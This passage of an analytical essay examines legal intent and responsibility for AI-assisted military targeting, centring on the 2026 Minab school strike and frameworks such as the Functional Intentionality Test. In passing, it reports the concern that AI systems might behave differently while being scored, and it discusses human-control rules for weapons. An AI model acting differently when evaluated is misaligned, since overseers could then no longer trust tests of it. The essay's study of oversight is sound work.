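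Gervais and Nay ask whether the law should, for a specific purpose, treat a machine's conduct as intentional. They propose weighing a set of factors to decide. They also ran experiments on whether AI agents keep to a goal through a series of failures and devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. When conduct counts as intentional, existing rules would attribute it to identifiable people or organisations, much as an employer answers for an employee. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for the machine.

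They agree with Ayres and Balkin that people should answer for what machines do. The approaches differ more over the planner that uses the hospital. On the functional view, a court could treat the damage as intended and impose heavier consequences on whoever deployed the planner, even if the planner's overall safety record was good.

Attributing a planner's aim to someone else works better for organisations than for individual officers. International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, often without proof that anyone meant to break the law, so treating a planner's aim as the state's would be a modest extension. But imprisoning an officer for an aim she did not share and could not have discovered would defeat the point of requiring a guilty mind. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay themselves recommend only a targeted use of recklessness and of endangerment offences.

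Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional agent before anything goes wrong. They worry that responsibility will otherwise disappear. The developers may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, the user may be too far from the decision, and the system cannot bear legal duties. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

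- purpose (*P*), or organising its behaviour around a stable objective
- foresight (*F*), or anticipating later consequences
- volition (*V*), or starting actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment (*T*), or persisting over time and through interruptions
- coherence (*C*), or keeping its means consistent with its ends

The overall score is the average:

(*P* + *F* + *V* + *T* + *C*) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 begin at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4, the highest, begins at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision. It scores about 3.0, which is level 3, so they would require a lawyer to approve important clauses. They want human oversight to increase with the score, and they want designers to keep systems at a level that suits their use, such as 1 or 2, by limiting memory, planning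 or freedom to act.

Hepworth and colleagues imagine an uncrewed vehicle rescuing a wounded soldier. It might score 4 each for purpose, commitment and coherence, and 3 each for foresight and volition. Its average would be 3.6, which would put it at the highest level. The qualities that raise its score also make it useful under mission command. An army could limit it to level 2, but it would then be more likely to stop at a fallen tree and wait for a radio message.

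Some ways of lowering the score would make a machine more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that designers could reduce foresight by limiting how far ahead a system plans, but a strike planner with less foresight might not predict that a blast would reach a hospital. The score also describes what a system can do in general, so it would not show whether a highly purposeful planner hit a particular hospital deliberately or by mistake. Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might behave differently while being scored.

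### Rules on human judgement and control

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive also calls for realistic testing, senior review of certain weapons before development and again before fielding, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It repeats a Pentagon principle that the relevant personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the AI they use, but does not say how much is appropriate.

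The directive concerns weapons, so it mostly does not cover software that suggests targets to officers, who then choose the weapon and approve the strike. An army could comply fully with the directive while its officers approved targets from a list they had no time to check.

A United Nations group of government experts has worked for years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with the "control" in meaningful human control, the standard that many other states and campaigners favour. The group's 2023 report suggested what control could involve, including limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and training for its operators. An officer can apply most of these measures without knowing how the weapon's software works.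 They would protect less against a planning system that misinterpreted its order, because it could stay within the permitted area and hours and still attack the wrong building.

The United States and China also addressed human control when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in the autumn of 2026. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Involvement is also a weaker requirement than control, since an officer who glances at a recommendation for ten seconds is involved in the decision.

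### What AI did and did not do at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the strike killed at least 156 civilians. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, and there is no final count. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside it. Air Force Times cites satellite images showing that a wall separated them by 2016. The school also had its own website by the time of the strike.

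Many people suspected AI because the US military was using it to help select targets on a large scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

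The published evidence suggests that the error behind the school strike came mainly from people and old records. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, reported that military investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably came from a common kind of human mistake. The Times also reported that Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not create targets directly.

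The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems did not communicate, according to The Decoder's summary. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If that is correct, the people using the software proceeded despite a useful warning from it.

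AI may still have played a part. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held on to it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by mid-September, so outsiders cannot check whether Maven or Claude brought the school to an officer's attention. The reply to Maoz on LessWrong treated Minab as the failure of an AI system with old data. There is good public evidence that the data were old, but not that an AI system played a role.

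### Whether the Minab strike was a war crime

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not strayed from the base next door. They said that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission's report is not legally binding.

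The attackers meant to hit the building, but this does not show that they meant to hit a school. If they believed it was still part of the base, they had neither direct nor oblique intent to attack civilians. The case for a war crime therefore depends on whether they were aware of a serious risk that they were wrong.

In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The school's walls were painted and satellite images showed play areas, so Bo finds it hard to believe that those responsible did not at least consciously accept the risk. But staff working through a very long list of targets may have missed even an obvious risk because they never looked at a recent picture, which would be negligence.

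The ignored alerts could be decisive in a criminal case, because a person who reads a warning that the intelligence is old and dismisses it to save time is aware of the risk. A prosecutor would still have to find that person and show what they knew, since the officer who approved the strike may never have seen the alert. The UN mission's conclusion was about the United States as a whole, whereas a criminal court has to convict individuals.

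Other lawyers also found gaps. Opinio Juris calls the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. The strike could still have broken the law without being a war crime, because a state can breach its duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take those precautions.

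Whether anyone collects the evidence depends partly on commanders. Just Security reports research finding that formal and informal signals of a commander's intent can shape what military investigators examine and conclude. Subordinates infer a commander's purpose from such signals as well as from written orders, and it may be one the commander would not have put in writing.

### What each position would have required beforehand

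The view that an officer needs only performance figures and rules of use fits the Minab case well, because a test or an audit could have found the known failures without anybody understanding a neural network. Someone who held this view would have measured how often entries in the target database were out of date. The simple remedy is a rule that nobody may strike a building without a recent picture of it, enforced by software that blocks the strike until somebody has looked at the picture. The alerts that CNN described apparently let users continue.

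Those who think interpreting systems are different would have wanted more testing of Claude and Maven before the war, if either handled the site. Testers could have given the system a record listing a building as a naval facility and a later note listing it as a school, then checked whether it found the note, which record it relied on and whether it told the officer about the conflict. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* makes a compatible legal argument, that the duty to verify targets should include making sure any AI used to support the decision is accurate and reliable. Bo argues that failing to set up such a platform to use recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

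Ayres and Balkin's approach would have required the care that a reasonable human targeting team takes, whether people or software compiled the list. Speed would not have excused a failure to look at the building if a slower team would have looked. Gervais and Nay's approach would have required the Pentagon to establish in advance who was responsible for the system's recommendations. That might have made it easier to determine responsibility among the analyst, the database managers and the officer who approved the strike, though it would not have corrected the error in the record.

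Chiappetta and Mahari's test would probably have given no warning. A database that stores an old label has no purpose or foresight, so it would score close to zero, a level at which they consider standard monitoring sufficient. Interpretability would not have helped with the database either, because the database had no hidden aim to find. If the accounts of human error are right, people made the decisions that led to the strike, so rules that only require a human decision would also have made little difference.

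Bad records had already led to deaths in an earlier American war. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American forces relied on faulty intelligence and bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because his staff had too much work.

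Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software that reads every note in every system might have found the note from 2019. But it would also have to interpret the note correctly, and an officer who has watched it clear a thousand buildings correctly will have less reason to check the next one herself. If the software then misreads a note, she may be unaware of any risk, and in that case a charge of recklessness against her would fail.
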